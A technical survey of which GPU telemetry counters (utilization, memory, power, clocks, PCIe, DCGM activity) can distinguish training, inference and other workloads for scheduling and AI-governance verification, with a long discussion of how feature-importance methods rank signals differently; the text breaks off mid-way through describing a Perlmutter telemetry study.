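# Which GPU telemetry signals identify a computing workload

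## What GPU counters report and what classifiers are asked to tell apart

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and data centers now buy them in large numbers because neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. While it runs, a GPU reports how busy it is, how much memory programs have allocated, how much power it draws, how hot it is and how fast its clocks run. These readings are called telemetry. Workload classification is the attempt to identify a job from its telemetry, usually with a classifier, which is a program fitted to labeled examples and then applied to unlabeled jobs.

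*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) explains that data-center operators want such labels to schedule jobs better, save power, predict failures and catch policy violations. Governance researchers want them to check what AI developers report about their training runs without reading anyone's code or data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes it as an open question whether the data that cloud companies already collect would be enough for this purpose.

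### What happens inside a GPU

A GPU consists mainly of arithmetic units and memory. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses the A100, an NVIDIA data-center chip, as its example. The A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which do the arithmetic, and 80 GB of memory that can deliver up to 2,039 GB per second. A program gives the GPU work by launching functions called kernels, and the hardware spreads the pieces of each kernel over the SMs. The most frequent operation in neural networks is the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A chip's peak speed is its number of SMs, times its clock rate, times the operations each SM can finish per clock tick. For the A100 at 1.41 GHz, that is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

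Few kernels reach the peak, because the numbers have to come from memory first. The GPU can fetch data for some threads while it calculates with others, so in a simplified model the slower activity sets the pace:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

On the V100, an older NVIDIA chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations and about 900 GB per second, arithmetic and memory access take equal time at roughly 139 operations per byte. Below that ratio, the arithmetic units wait for memory. The guide calculates that a neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples at once, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. With a single example, the layer performs 1 operation per byte and memory is the bottleneck. The same layer can therefore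 load the chip very differently depending on how many examples it processes at once, and any attempt to recognize a network from its telemetry has to account for this.

### Training and inference

A neural network is a chain of such layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. In a forward pass, the GPU runs an input through the layers to compute an output. Inference, the use of a finished network, consists only of forward passes.

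Training repeats a longer cycle, the training step, which has three parts:

1. The forward pass computes outputs for a batch of examples, and the program measures how far they are from the desired ones.
2. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight changed.
3. The optimizer update shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

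*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Most layers need two multiplications in the backward pass, each the size of the one in the forward pass, to compute the gradients for the weights and for the layer's inputs. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per example as inference. Telemetry doesn't reliably show this difference, because no GPU counter reports operations per example, and an inference server that processes three times as many examples does as much arithmetic as the training job.

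Two other differences leave some trace. Training has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them, and it rewrites the weights at every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes detecting that rewriting directly, by monitoring changes to values in memory, and rates the idea as feasible within about three years. Today's coarse counters report only how much memory a program has allocated, not whether the contents of that memory change.

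### The coarse counters

Operators read the GPU's telemetry through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on it. Rahman and Tajdari poll nine of its counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clocks, and traffic to and from the host computer. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides all nine, and polling them doesn't measurably slow the job. Profilers, which programmers use to study single kernels, can slow a job far more. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of one profiler-based monitoring scheme at 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

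The definitions below follow the nvidia-smi manual from NVIDIA; the last column gives the physical cause.

| Counter | Unit | NVIDIA's definition | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of the past sample period in which "one or more kernels was executing" | The host keeps supplying kernels, or the GPU waits for data, the processor or the network |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of the past sample period in which device memory "was being read or written" | Kernels fetch weights and inputs and store results |
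| Memory used, memory free | MiB | Used and available size of the on-board memory | Programs reserve space for weights, intermediate results and caches |
| Power draw | W | Draw of the entire board, as an average over the last second or as the last measured value | Transistors switch in the arithmetic units and the memory; some current flows even at idle |
| Temperature | °C | "Core GPU temperature" | Heat that the chip has given off and the cooling has not yet removed |
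| Core clock (SM clock) | MHz | Current frequency of the SM clock | The GPU speeds up for work and slows down at idle or at its power and temperature limits |
| Memory clock | MHz | Current frequency of the memory clock | The GPU switches its memory between a few speeds, or an operator fixes one |
| PCIe traffic, sent and received | MB/s | Throughput across the PCIe bus "over the past 20ms" | The host sends input data and the GPU returns results |

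Some of these names are misleading. GPU utilization measures how much of the time the GPU is working, not how much of the chip is in use. Memory utilization also measures time, so it can be near zero on a GPU whose memory is full. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this counter in its column descriptions as "Percentage of memory utilized", which readers will naturally take to mean the amount occupied. Both utilization figures cover a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. NVIDIA's tool currently doesn't support either reading on a GPU that an operator has split into several isolated instances.

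The manual divides a GPU's total memory into reserved, used and free memory, so on a given card the used and free readings give a classifier nearly the same information. The driver may hold a small amount of memory even when no job is running. On machines where the operating system manages the GPU's memory, pages typically stay allocated after a program ends, so the reading may reflect the previous job as much as the current one.

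The PCIe counter measures traffic on the usual link between a GPU and its host computer. Each reading covers the shortest period of any of the counters, only the last 20 milliseconds, so someone who polls once a second observes 2 percent of the time. Polling at that rate will show a steady stream of input data but will usually miss a short burst, such as a training job might load before each step. NVIDIA warns that some systems connect the host and the GPU over a different link, and on those systems the PCIe figure may not represent the main flow of data.

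### Three questions for a classifier

"Which workload is this?" can mean at least three things, and published accuracies answer different ones.

Tang and colleagues try to identify which network architecture is running. Their classifier has to choose among 26 architectures from ten families, including image networks such as VGG and ResNet, the language model BERT and several networks for graph data. Some of the classes are closely related, since the labelled jobs, which come from a research cluster at MIT, include versions of VGG with 11, 16 and 19 layers. The classifier receives seven series per GPU (both utilization figures, memory used and free, the temperatures of chip and memory, and power) over about 60 seconds. All the labelled jobs are training jobs, so a high score on this benchmark is no evidence about inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an analysis of what cloud companies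 could contribute to AI regulation, argues that a provider could almost never verify the architecture without knowing parts of the customer's code or data. This is compatible with a high score on the benchmark, because picking the likeliest of 26 known networks is much easier than confirming what a customer says about a network that nobody else has seen.

Rahman and Tajdari classify activity as training, inference or something other than AI. They recorded 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, which includes physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle GPUs. These categories are less distinct than they appear. *Governing Through the Cloud* divides the life of an AI model into design, training, enhancement and deployment, and places fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) under enhancement. But fine-tuning also consists of forward passes,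 backward passes and optimizer updates, so a classifier that recognizes the training step may not distinguish it from the original training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge, and that the boundary may matter less for regulation as developers use more computation at inference time.

The remaining question is how much computation a job performs. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this compute accounting and keeps it apart from classification, since it concerns the magnitude of a job and not its class. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) draws the same line. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the time and an assumed fraction of the peak. Take 1,000 A100s that run for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) at 40 percent of their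 peak:

$$1{,}000 \times 3.12\times10^{14} \times 2.59\times10^{6} \times 0.4 \approx 3.2\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

For comparison, US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs that used more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 300 times as many. An estimate of a customer's total operations is useful even when nobody knows what the job was, because no single job can have used more than the total.

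*Governing Through the Cloud* also describes a measured version, which replaces the assumed fraction with readings of how heavily the chip's cores were used. NVIDIA's GPU utilization metric is unsuitable for this because it reads 100 percent when a kernel occupies one of the A100's 108 SMs for the whole sample period, even if the other 107 are idle. Multiplying by that reading would overstate the computation, possibly by a factor of a hundred.

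More generally, a signal that helps answer one question may be useless for another. Memory used should help separate a small network from a large one, since more weights need more space. It is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because the allocation stays in place when the job stalls. Power rises with the work done, though not in proportion, so energy over a month gives a rough idea of the total computation. It is little help in identifying the architecture, because many different architectures can draw 300 watts. GPU utilization distinguishes an idle chip from a busy one, but it may be close to 100 percent for both a training run and a crowded inference server. These points follow from what the counters measure, but finding out how much each signal adds to a classifier's accuracy requires experiments.

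### Level and shape

Classifiers usually work on features rather than raw readings. A feature is a number that summarizes a window of readings, such as the mean power over 30 seconds. Most features describe either a signal's level, which is its average value, or its shape, which is how it varies within the window.

Suppose a GPU reports these ten power readings, one per second, in watts (the numbers are invented):

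300, 300, 300, 300, 200, 300, 300, 300, 300, 200

The sum is 2,800, so the mean is 280 W. That is the level. Eight readings lie 20 W above the mean and two lie 80 W below it, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\times20^2 + 2\times80^2}{10}} = \sqrt{1{,}600} = 40\ \text{W}$$

The standard deviation, which measures spread, and the period both describe the shape of the series. The period is 5 seconds because that is the shortest shift that makes the series coincide with itself. In a real job, the dips might be pauses in which the GPU waits for the next batch of data.

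Some of these numbers can change while others stay the same. Ten readings of 280 W would have the same mean but no spread and no period. If the two low readings came first, the mean and standard deviation would still be 280 W and 40 W, but the readings would no longer have a period. Rahman and Tajdari use mean power and mean utilization to describe the level. To describe the shape, they use periodicity, autocorrelation (how well a series matches a shifted copy of itself) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.14 for the original readings).

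Sampling affects the shape of a series much more than its level. If the same job ran its cycle five times faster, with 0.8 seconds at 300 W and 0.2 seconds at 200 W, every one-second average would be 280 W and the series would look flat. At one reading per second, no rhythm shorter than two seconds can appear at its true period, and many training steps are shorter than that. Samsi and colleagues logged the MIT cluster's GPUs every 100 milliseconds, which can preserve faster rhythms in the power readings but helps less with utilization, because each utilization value already covers at least a sixth of a second.

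## How the contribution of one signal is measured

Suppose a classifier reads seven signals and labels 90 percent of jobs correctly. A researcher can measure how much power draw contributes to that result in several ways. She can train a classifier on power alone and report its accuracy. She can retrain the original classifier without power and report how much accuracy it loses, which is called an ablation. Or she can leave the classifier unchanged and compute a score for how much it relied on power. These methods can rank the same signals differently without any being wrong, because they measure different things.

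Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define measures of a variable's importance for an ideal predictor with unlimited data and point out that they "need not agree". They explain that a variable's value on its own matters when deciding whether one cheap measurement would be enough, while the value it adds to all the others matters when deciding whether to collect it as well. So an operator who can log only one counter should look at single-signal results, and an operator who already logs six and is considering a seventh should look at the ablation.

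### Information in bits

Information theory makes the two questions precise. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the workload class $Y$ is before anyone looks at the telemetry:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty-six equally common architectures would have $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. The mutual information between the class and a signal $X$ is the amount of uncertainty that the signal removes on average:

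$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

This is how much someone who knows nothing else learns about the class by reading $X$. As an invented example, suppose half of all jobs are training and half are inference, and power exceeds 250 W in 90 percent of the training jobs and 10 percent of the inference jobs. A classifier that guesses "training" above 250 W and "inference" otherwise is right 90 percent of the time. Knowing whether power exceeds 250 W reduces the uncertainty about the class from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so power contributes 0.53 bits.

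The conditional mutual information is what $X$ adds for someone who has already read another signal $Z$:

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

The first quantity corresponds to the single-signal test and the second to the ablation, where $Z$ is the set of all remaining signals. Both quantities are properties of the data, and a particular classifier may extract less information than the signals contain.

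### Two examples

In the first example, the signals are memory used and memory free on an 80 GB card. If we ignore the small reserved part, memory free is 80 GB minus memory used. Suppose every training job uses 60 GB, every inference job uses 20 GB, and both classes are equally common. Either signal alone identifies the class, so $I(Y;\text{used}) = I(Y;\text{free}) = 1$ bit. Once memory used is known, memory free adds no information about the class, so $I(Y;\text{free} \mid \text{used}) = 0$, and the same holds with the signals swapped.

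In the second example, the signals are utilization and power, and each is either high or low. All four combinations are equally common. Jobs of class A have matching readings (both high or both low), and jobs of class B have one high and one low. Half of the jobs with high power belong to A and half to B, and the same is true for low power, so $I(Y;\text{power}) = 0$. Utilization alone is also uninformative. But once utilization is known, power determines the class, so $I(Y;\text{power} \mid \text{utilization}) = 1$ bit.

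Real GPUs won't show this effect as clearly, because utilization and power mostly rise together, but a weaker form is likely. Power depends partly on how much of the chip is working, which GPU utilization doesn't measure. High utilization with modest power therefore suggests kernels that leave many of the arithmetic units idle, which can't be inferred from either reading alone.

Redundancy is information that signals repeat, and synergy is information they provide only in combination. Most pairs of real signals probably have some of both, and mutual information can't separate them. For example, if power provides 0.3 bits whether or not utilization is already known, it may supply 0.3 bits that utilization lacks. Or it may repeat 0.3 bits that utilization already has and add 0.3 bits through the combination. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews methods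 for splitting the total and counts at least 19, with no consensus on which is best.

### Credit inside a fitted classifier

Many papers report feature importance instead of single-signal accuracy or ablations. It takes less computation because it needs only one trained classifier. For decision trees, the most common version is split gain. A tree sorts jobs with a series of tests, such as whether power exceeds 250 W. Each test divides a group of jobs into smaller groups whose classes are less mixed. The gain is the reduction in mixing, weighted by the share of jobs that reach the test. A signal's score is the sum of the gains from all tests that use it, averaged over the trees.

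In the first example, testing memory used first determines the class, so memory used is credited with the whole bit and memory free with nothing. If the tree tests memory free first, memory free is credited with the whole bit instead. In the second example, the first signal tested is credited with nothing, because both resulting groups are still half A and half B, and the second is credited with the whole bit. If the order of the tests is random, each signal in both examples averages half a bit.

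This agrees with a theorem that Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) prove in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. They consider an idealized forest with unlimited data, infinitely many trees and a randomly chosen signal at every split. In such a forest, split gain in bits equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The rule adds the players one at a time, records how much the payoff grows when each one joins, and averages over all possible orders. With only two signals, their formula reduces to

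$$\text{score}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;X) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;X \mid Z)$$

| Quantity | Memory used and memory free | Utilization and power |
|---|---|---|
| Information in either signal alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information in both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss when one signal is removed | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Score of each signal | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

All four signals get the same score, although an operator could stop logging memory free without losing anything and would lose everything if they stopped logging power. The score averages the two quantities an operator would want to know, and nobody can recover them from the average.

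Ordinary forests deviate from the ideal because each split uses only the strongest of several candidate signals. Sutera and colleagues note that a useful signal may then be passed over for a slightly better one at every split and score zero. With unlimited data, a signal that holds information found nowhere else always scores above zero, so a score of zero means that the other signals can replace it, but a low score doesn't. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) shows that split gain divides the explained variance cleanly among the inputs when they are independent and don't interact. Otherwise, Scornet considers the importance of a variable "intrinsically ill-defined". GPU counters are not independent, since running kernels draw power and power heats the chip.

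### How correlated signals divide the credit

Telemetry classifiers usually compute several features from each signal, such as the mean, median and maximum of power, and these features largely repeat one another. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives a regression example in which a variable's Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, where $\beta$ is the size of the effect and $d$ is the number of correlated variables that share it. If ten features carry nearly the same information about power, each gets about a tenth of the credit, and all ten may rank below a weaker signal that has only one feature. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) proves that, in an idealized forest, adding an exact copy of a variable lowers the original's score and raises the scores of variables that interact with it.

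How credit is divided between correlated signals also depends on the type of classifier. The documentation of XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, compares random forests and boosting on a pair of perfectly correlated features. In a random forest, the trees are independent, so about half use one feature and half use the other, which splits the credit. In boosting, each new tree concentrates on the errors of the earlier trees. Once the earlier trees have used one feature, the other adds little, so in theory one of the two, determined by chance, gets all the credit. An XGBoost ranking, including the one researchers computed for the MIT Supercloud data, may therefore place a signal near the bottom only because the trees used a similar signal first.

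To measure permutation importance, as scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* describes it, the researcher shuffles one feature's values among the test examples, so that each job gets another job's reading, and measures how far the accuracy falls. She doesn't need to look inside the trees. She also doesn't retrain the classifier, so it can't learn to rely on other features instead. If a classifier in the first example relies only on the memory-used reading, shuffling that reading cuts its accuracy from 100 to 50 percent. An ablation would show no loss, because the retrained classifier would switch to memory free.

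The method can also understate a feature's importance. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest on a breast-cancer dataset with many overlapping measurements, and the forest reaches 97 percent accuracy on test data. Shuffling any single feature lowers accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points, so no feature appears important. The example then groups the correlated features, keeps one from each group and trains a new forest, which again reaches 97 percent. The documentation for ELI5, a library for inspecting classifiers, warns that deleting features below an importance threshold may remove a whole correlated group, however useful the group is.

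In simulations reported in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024), permutation importance in random forests also ranked two correlated features too high once their correlation reached about 0.5. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains how this can happen. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that don't occur in the data, and the classifier's output for them is close to arbitrary. For example, shuffling the memory-used signal would produce records of 80 GB cards with 60 GB used and 60 GB free. Poor results on such records don't show how much the classifier needs that signal on real ones.

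### A GPU cluster with two rankings

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, computed both kinds of ranking on the same data. They studied about 40 million job records from Alibaba's GPU clusters. In 52.7 percent of the records, the job received its GPUs but never became ready to run. They trained boosted trees to predict readiness from nine attributes in five groups. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random ready job above a random unready one, was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for chance.

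They then calculated each group's share of the Shapley values, removed each group in turn, and trained models on single groups. The three strongest groups came out as follows:

| Group | Share of Shapley values | Change in AUC when removed | AUC when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile (four attributes) | 38.3% | −0.033 | 0.615 |
| Declared duration | 25.6% | −0.067 | 0.657 |
| GPU model | 18.3% | −0.041 | 0.622 |

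Job profile ranks clearly first by Shapley value but third by ablation, where removing duration lowers accuracy twice as much. Zhang and Liao give two reasons for the difference. First, their Shapley score sums absolute contributions over all attributes in a group, which favors a group of four, like job profile, over a group of one. Job profile's share is under 10 percent per attribute. Second, ablation results depend on whether the remaining attributes can replace the removed ones. In addition, their Shapley values measure how far a group moves the model's prediction, and a group can move predictions a lot without making them much more accurate.

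Duration leads by a wide margin in the ablation. The order of the other two is less certain, since they differ by only 0.008 and the full model's AUC has an uncertainty of about ±0.006. Request size, the number of GPUs requested for a job, ranks last under both methods.

The study is relevant here because it shows that, on a real GPU cluster, two common methods can disagree about which input ranks first. But it provides no evidence about which telemetry signals identify a workload. Its model predicts whether a job will ever become ready, using attributes of the request and its scheduling but no GPU counters. One of these inputs is the job type, such as training or inference, which a workload classifier would have to predict.

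### What a convincing test needs

A test of one signal's contribution should include the accuracy with that signal alone and the accuracy with all the other signals. If a signal does well alone but removing it doesn't lower accuracy, the other signals can substitute for it. If it is useless alone but accuracy drops substantially without it, it is useful in combination with other signals. For the seven series in the MIT benchmark, this takes 15 classifiers: seven with one signal, seven with six, and one with all seven. Training on every possible combination would take only 127.

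Removing a signal means removing every feature computed from it, and near-copies such as memory used and memory free should be removed together. Otherwise, an important signal can seem unimportant both when tested alone and when removed. If the second example had two identical power readings, either one would be useless alone and harmless to remove, but removing both would leave the classifier guessing. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe a related case where a noisy stand-in for a signal is useless alone and adds nothing to the full set, but can still receive Shapley credit.

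The researcher should also tune each smaller classifier separately, because bad tuning can make a single signal look less useful than it is. When Yasenov and Adams-Cohen trained boosted trees on single variables, they reused settings chosen for the full set of variables. They warn that this can cause overfitting, which makes a variable's predictions appear worse than a constant guess.

Finally, the test jobs must be absent from the training data. Zhang and Liao kept all records from one machine on the same side of the split, because a model could otherwise memorize whether that machine's jobs usually become ready. Splitting up the telemetry from a single job carries the same risk. If a researcher cuts a ten-minute job into ten windows and distributes them at random, some will probably end up in the training data and others in the test data. The classifier could then recognize the job by its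 exact memory allocation, without having learned anything about the class. That would inflate the overall accuracy. It would also inflate the apparent contribution of memory used in particular, because an allocation often stays constant for a whole run. All windows from a job, and from all the GPUs it runs on, therefore belong on the same side of the split.

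## GPU utilization and memory utilization

NVIDIA's NVML documentation page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilization as the share of a sample period in which a kernel is executing, and memory utilization as the share in which device memory is being read or written.

GPU utilization and memory utilization measure the share of time a GPU is active, not how much work it does. If a GPU runs kernels for 0.8 seconds of a one-second sample period and then waits 0.2 seconds for its next batch of data, GPU utilization is 80 percent. If the kernels access memory for 0.3 seconds, memory utilization is 30 percent. GPU utilization stays at 80 percent if a second program runs its kernels during the same 0.8 seconds. Similarly, light memory traffic produces the same memory utilization as traffic at full bandwidth if both last equally long.

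*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes GPU utilization as also including time when a copy engine, the hardware that moves data between the GPU and its host, is active. A pause in which the GPU only receives data would therefore look busy, whereas it looks idle under NVIDIA's definition.

### Two programs that both read 100 percent

Sheinberg and colleagues ran 20-second tests on an A100 with a kernel that only loops, varying how many of the chip's 108 SMs it occupied. Even on one SM, such a loop can make nvidia-smi show 100 percent GPU utilization.

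Another program might repeatedly multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each multiplication needs $2 \times 16{,}384^3 \approx 8.8$ trillion operations, which take an A100 at least 28 milliseconds at peak speed. If the host always has the next multiplication ready, GPU utilization is again 100 percent, even though this program may keep all 108 SMs busy and the loop needs only one.

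Memory utilization would probably separate these two programs, since the loop needs no data and the multiplication must fetch its inputs. But it wouldn't show how much arithmetic the multiplication does. The two inputs and the result fill 1.6 GB, which the A100's memory can transfer in 0.8 milliseconds, or 3 percent of the time the arithmetic takes. The actual utilization reading depends on how often the kernel refetches the same numbers and how it spreads those fetches over time.

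On real machines too, there is a large gap between how long a GPU is busy and how much work it does. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 7,399 jobs over ten days in fall 2024 on a university cluster with 319 A100s. For each job, they compared nvidia-smi's readings with a finer measure of SM activity and found that the two differed systematically. By the finer measure, half of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 5 percent SM activity.

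### One name for several quantities

The MIT Supercloud benchmark's misleading description of memory utilization is part of a wider confusion, because some researchers use the term for the amount of memory occupied. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Perlmutter supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, defines memory utilization as used memory divided by used plus free memory. *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* (Li, Arora and colleagues), a study of the MIT cluster, applies the term to memory bandwidth and calls the occupied share "memory size utilization".

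Li and colleagues report a median memory utilization of 2 percent for jobs at MIT, and Sencan and colleagues report an average of 28.64 percent for jobs on Perlmutter, but the two figures measure different things and can't be compared directly. The MIT figure describes memory traffic averaged over a job, while the Perlmutter figure is the largest share of memory that a job occupied. The closest MIT equivalent is the median memory size utilization, 9 percent, but that is also an average over the run rather than a peak.

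"SM utilization" has the same problem. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) uses it for the number of SMs that a kernel needs, while Li and colleagues use it for the GPU utilization reading from nvidia-smi, which measures the share of time that a kernel is executing. They found a median of 16 percent, compared with 2 percent for memory utilization, and concluded that the cluster's workloads were more compute-intensive than memory-intensive. The two readings don't support that conclusion, because a kernel that spends most of its time waiting for memory still counts as executing, so GPU utilization will nearly always be higher than memory utilization.

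### Pauses, bursts and idle gaps

Both readings are more useful for showing when a GPU stops and starts. A training job pauses if the host can't load data fast enough, and it may also pause at a checkpoint, when the program saves the weights to storage, usually at a fixed interval. Validation tests the unfinished network on examples outside the training data. This takes only forward passes, so GPU utilization may dip when validation begins and ends, and memory utilization may settle at a different level in between.

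The same network on the same inference server can show any level of GPU utilization, depending on how many requests it receives per second. If each request occupies the GPU for 40 milliseconds and the server handles them one at a time, five requests per second produce a reading of 20 percent and 25 produce 100 percent.

The cause of a single dip in GPU utilization is hard to identify, so a classifier has to rely on how long the dips last and how far apart they are. Short dips may barely register, since a 50-millisecond pause lowers a one-second reading by only 5 percentage points. Programs can also load data and write checkpoints in the background without stopping the GPU.

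Li and colleagues measured how real jobs alternate between active and idle phases, but not what caused each idle phase. They studied 47,120 GPU jobs, mostly deep learning or other machine learning, over 125 days on 448 V100s. For 2,149 jobs, they logged the full time series at 100-millisecond intervals. The median job was active for 84 percent of its run time, but a quarter were active for 14 percent or less and another quarter for 95 percent or more. Utilization was fairly steady within active phases, with a median coefficient of variation of 14 percent for GPU utilization and 14.6 percent for memory utilization. Much of the variation in these series must therefore come from switches between active and idle phases.

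The lengths of the phases varied a lot. Their median coefficient of variation was 126 percent for idle phases and 169 percent for active ones, from which Li and colleagues conclude that the phases don't recur at fixed intervals. If that were true, it would be bad news for classifiers that look for a rhythm. But a job can repeat itself exactly and still produce such numbers. Consider an invented job with this cycle:

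1. It trains for 10 minutes without a pause.
2. It validates in 20 one-second bursts, each after a one-second stall.
3. It writes a checkpoint for 20 seconds while the GPU waits.

The cycle lasts exactly 11 minutes, yet the coefficient of variation is about 210 percent for the idle phases and 430 percent for the active ones. The MIT figures rule out a single constant period, but determining whether the jobs had longer cycles would require a periodicity test on the time series.

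The average level of utilization reflects how people use the cluster as much as what they run. Li and colleagues sorted jobs by how they ended. Median GPU utilization was 21 percent for jobs that finished normally and 15 percent for jobs that users stopped early, which were often trials of different training settings. It was 0 percent for jobs that failed during development and for interactive sessions that ran until their time limit. Those sessions made up 3.5 percent of jobs but used 18.2 percent of GPU hours. Utilization also varied widely among jobs from the same user, with a median coefficient of variation of 121 percent.

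These results come from small jobs on older chips. About 84 percent of the jobs used one GPU, and fewer than 1 percent used nine or more. A training run on thousands of GPUs is likely to have fewer idle gaps, because its developer has a strong financial reason to remove them.

### When the reading stays near 100 percent

That incentive leads to the main weakness of GPU utilization. When a job constantly supplies the GPU with kernels, utilization stays at 100% for hours. The series has zero standard deviation and no period, so a classifier can tell little more than that the GPU is not idle. A cryptocurrency miner or the looping kernel on one SM could produce the same series as a training run.

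High GPU utilization readings are common among the jobs that use the most computing time. Sencan and colleagues examined 118,276 Perlmutter jobs from July 2024. Of these, 62.75 percent reached at least 75 percent GPU utilization at some point, and those jobs accounted for 80 percent of the node hours. These are peak values, so they don't show how many jobs stayed at that level.

Memory utilization reaches its maximum less often than GPU utilization does. On the MIT cluster, almost no jobs ever reached maximum memory utilization, and only 4 percent averaged more than 50 percent, whereas 22 percent reached 100 percent GPU utilization at least once. Memory utilization may therefore still distinguish some jobs whose GPU utilization stays at its maximum.

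How much memory utilization adds to GPU utilization is less clear. *Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter* (Cankur, Austin and Bhatele, 2025) compared the two signals across 345,154 jobs from August to December 2023. The rank correlation between the jobs' average GPU utilization and average memory utilization was 0.59. For a measure of how unsteady each signal was over time, the correlation was 0.83. The two signals are therefore more alike in their unsteadiness than in their averages, probably because both fall when the GPU stops. This suggests that average memory utilization is the part worth adding, but a correlation across all jobs can't show whether the differences between the two signals help to identify a workload.

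### Activity counters

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring tool for operators, measures in more detail which parts of the chip are busy. The table shows the expected readings for the two programs described earlier. These follow from the metric definitions in the Perlmutter and Princeton studies.

| Reading | What it measures | Loop on one SM | Large matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
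| GPU utilization | Time with at least one kernel executing | 100% | 100% |
| SM activity | Time with at least one warp (a group of threads that run together) active, averaged over all SMs | 0.9% | Near 100% |
| Tensor activity | Cycles in which the matrix units were active | 0% | High |
| FP16, FP32 and FP64 activity | Cycles in which the units for 16-, 32- or 64-bit arithmetic were active | Low | Low |
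| Memory-interface activity | Cycles in which data moved to or from device memory | Near 0% | Depends on how often the kernel refetches data |

SM activity corrects the worst error of GPU utilization because it reflects how many SMs are in use. On a GPU with 108 SMs, it falls to 1/108 when only one is in use. It still counts an SM as active while its warps wait for memory, so a high value doesn't prove that the chip is doing much calculation. The arithmetic counters measure calculation more directly, and they also show which number formats a job uses. Physical simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, while neural networks mostly run on the matrix units at lower precision.

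Matrix-unit activity does not prove that a job is machine learning. Cankur and colleagues found it alongside 64-bit activity in 16.4 percent of the 2023 jobs. They point out that NVIDIA's mathematical libraries may use matrix units even if the programmer didn't request them.

Collecting activity counters adds little overhead. Sheinberg and colleagues read them every 100 milliseconds for several months, using about 0.9 percent of one processor core per machine, with a negligible effect on the GPUs. On NVIDIA GPUs from the Hopper generation onward, NVML itself can sample such readings. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes how nvidia-smi displays them, both for a whole GPU and for the separate instances of a divided one. Operators with recent chips can therefore get more detail than the coarse counters provide without running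 a slow profiler.

Profiling every kernel adds far more overhead. Rahman and Tajdari cite overhead figures from a study called WAVE that, if all of it is added run time, would make a one-hour job take between 13 and 54 hours. Even such detailed measurements can be ambiguous, because "occupancy" can refer to two different percentages. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) describes a kernel that keeps 7.6 warps active on each SM, which is 12 percent of the 64 warps that an SM can hold but 95 percent of the 8 that this kernel's resource needs allow.

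### The roofline rule on Perlmutter

*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues) uses activity counters to study 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from March 2025. Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU nodes with four A100s each, and its staff log the counters every ten seconds. Besides the readings in the table, the study uses memory used, temperature, total energy, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. It excludes staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs averaging below 1 percent GPU utilization.

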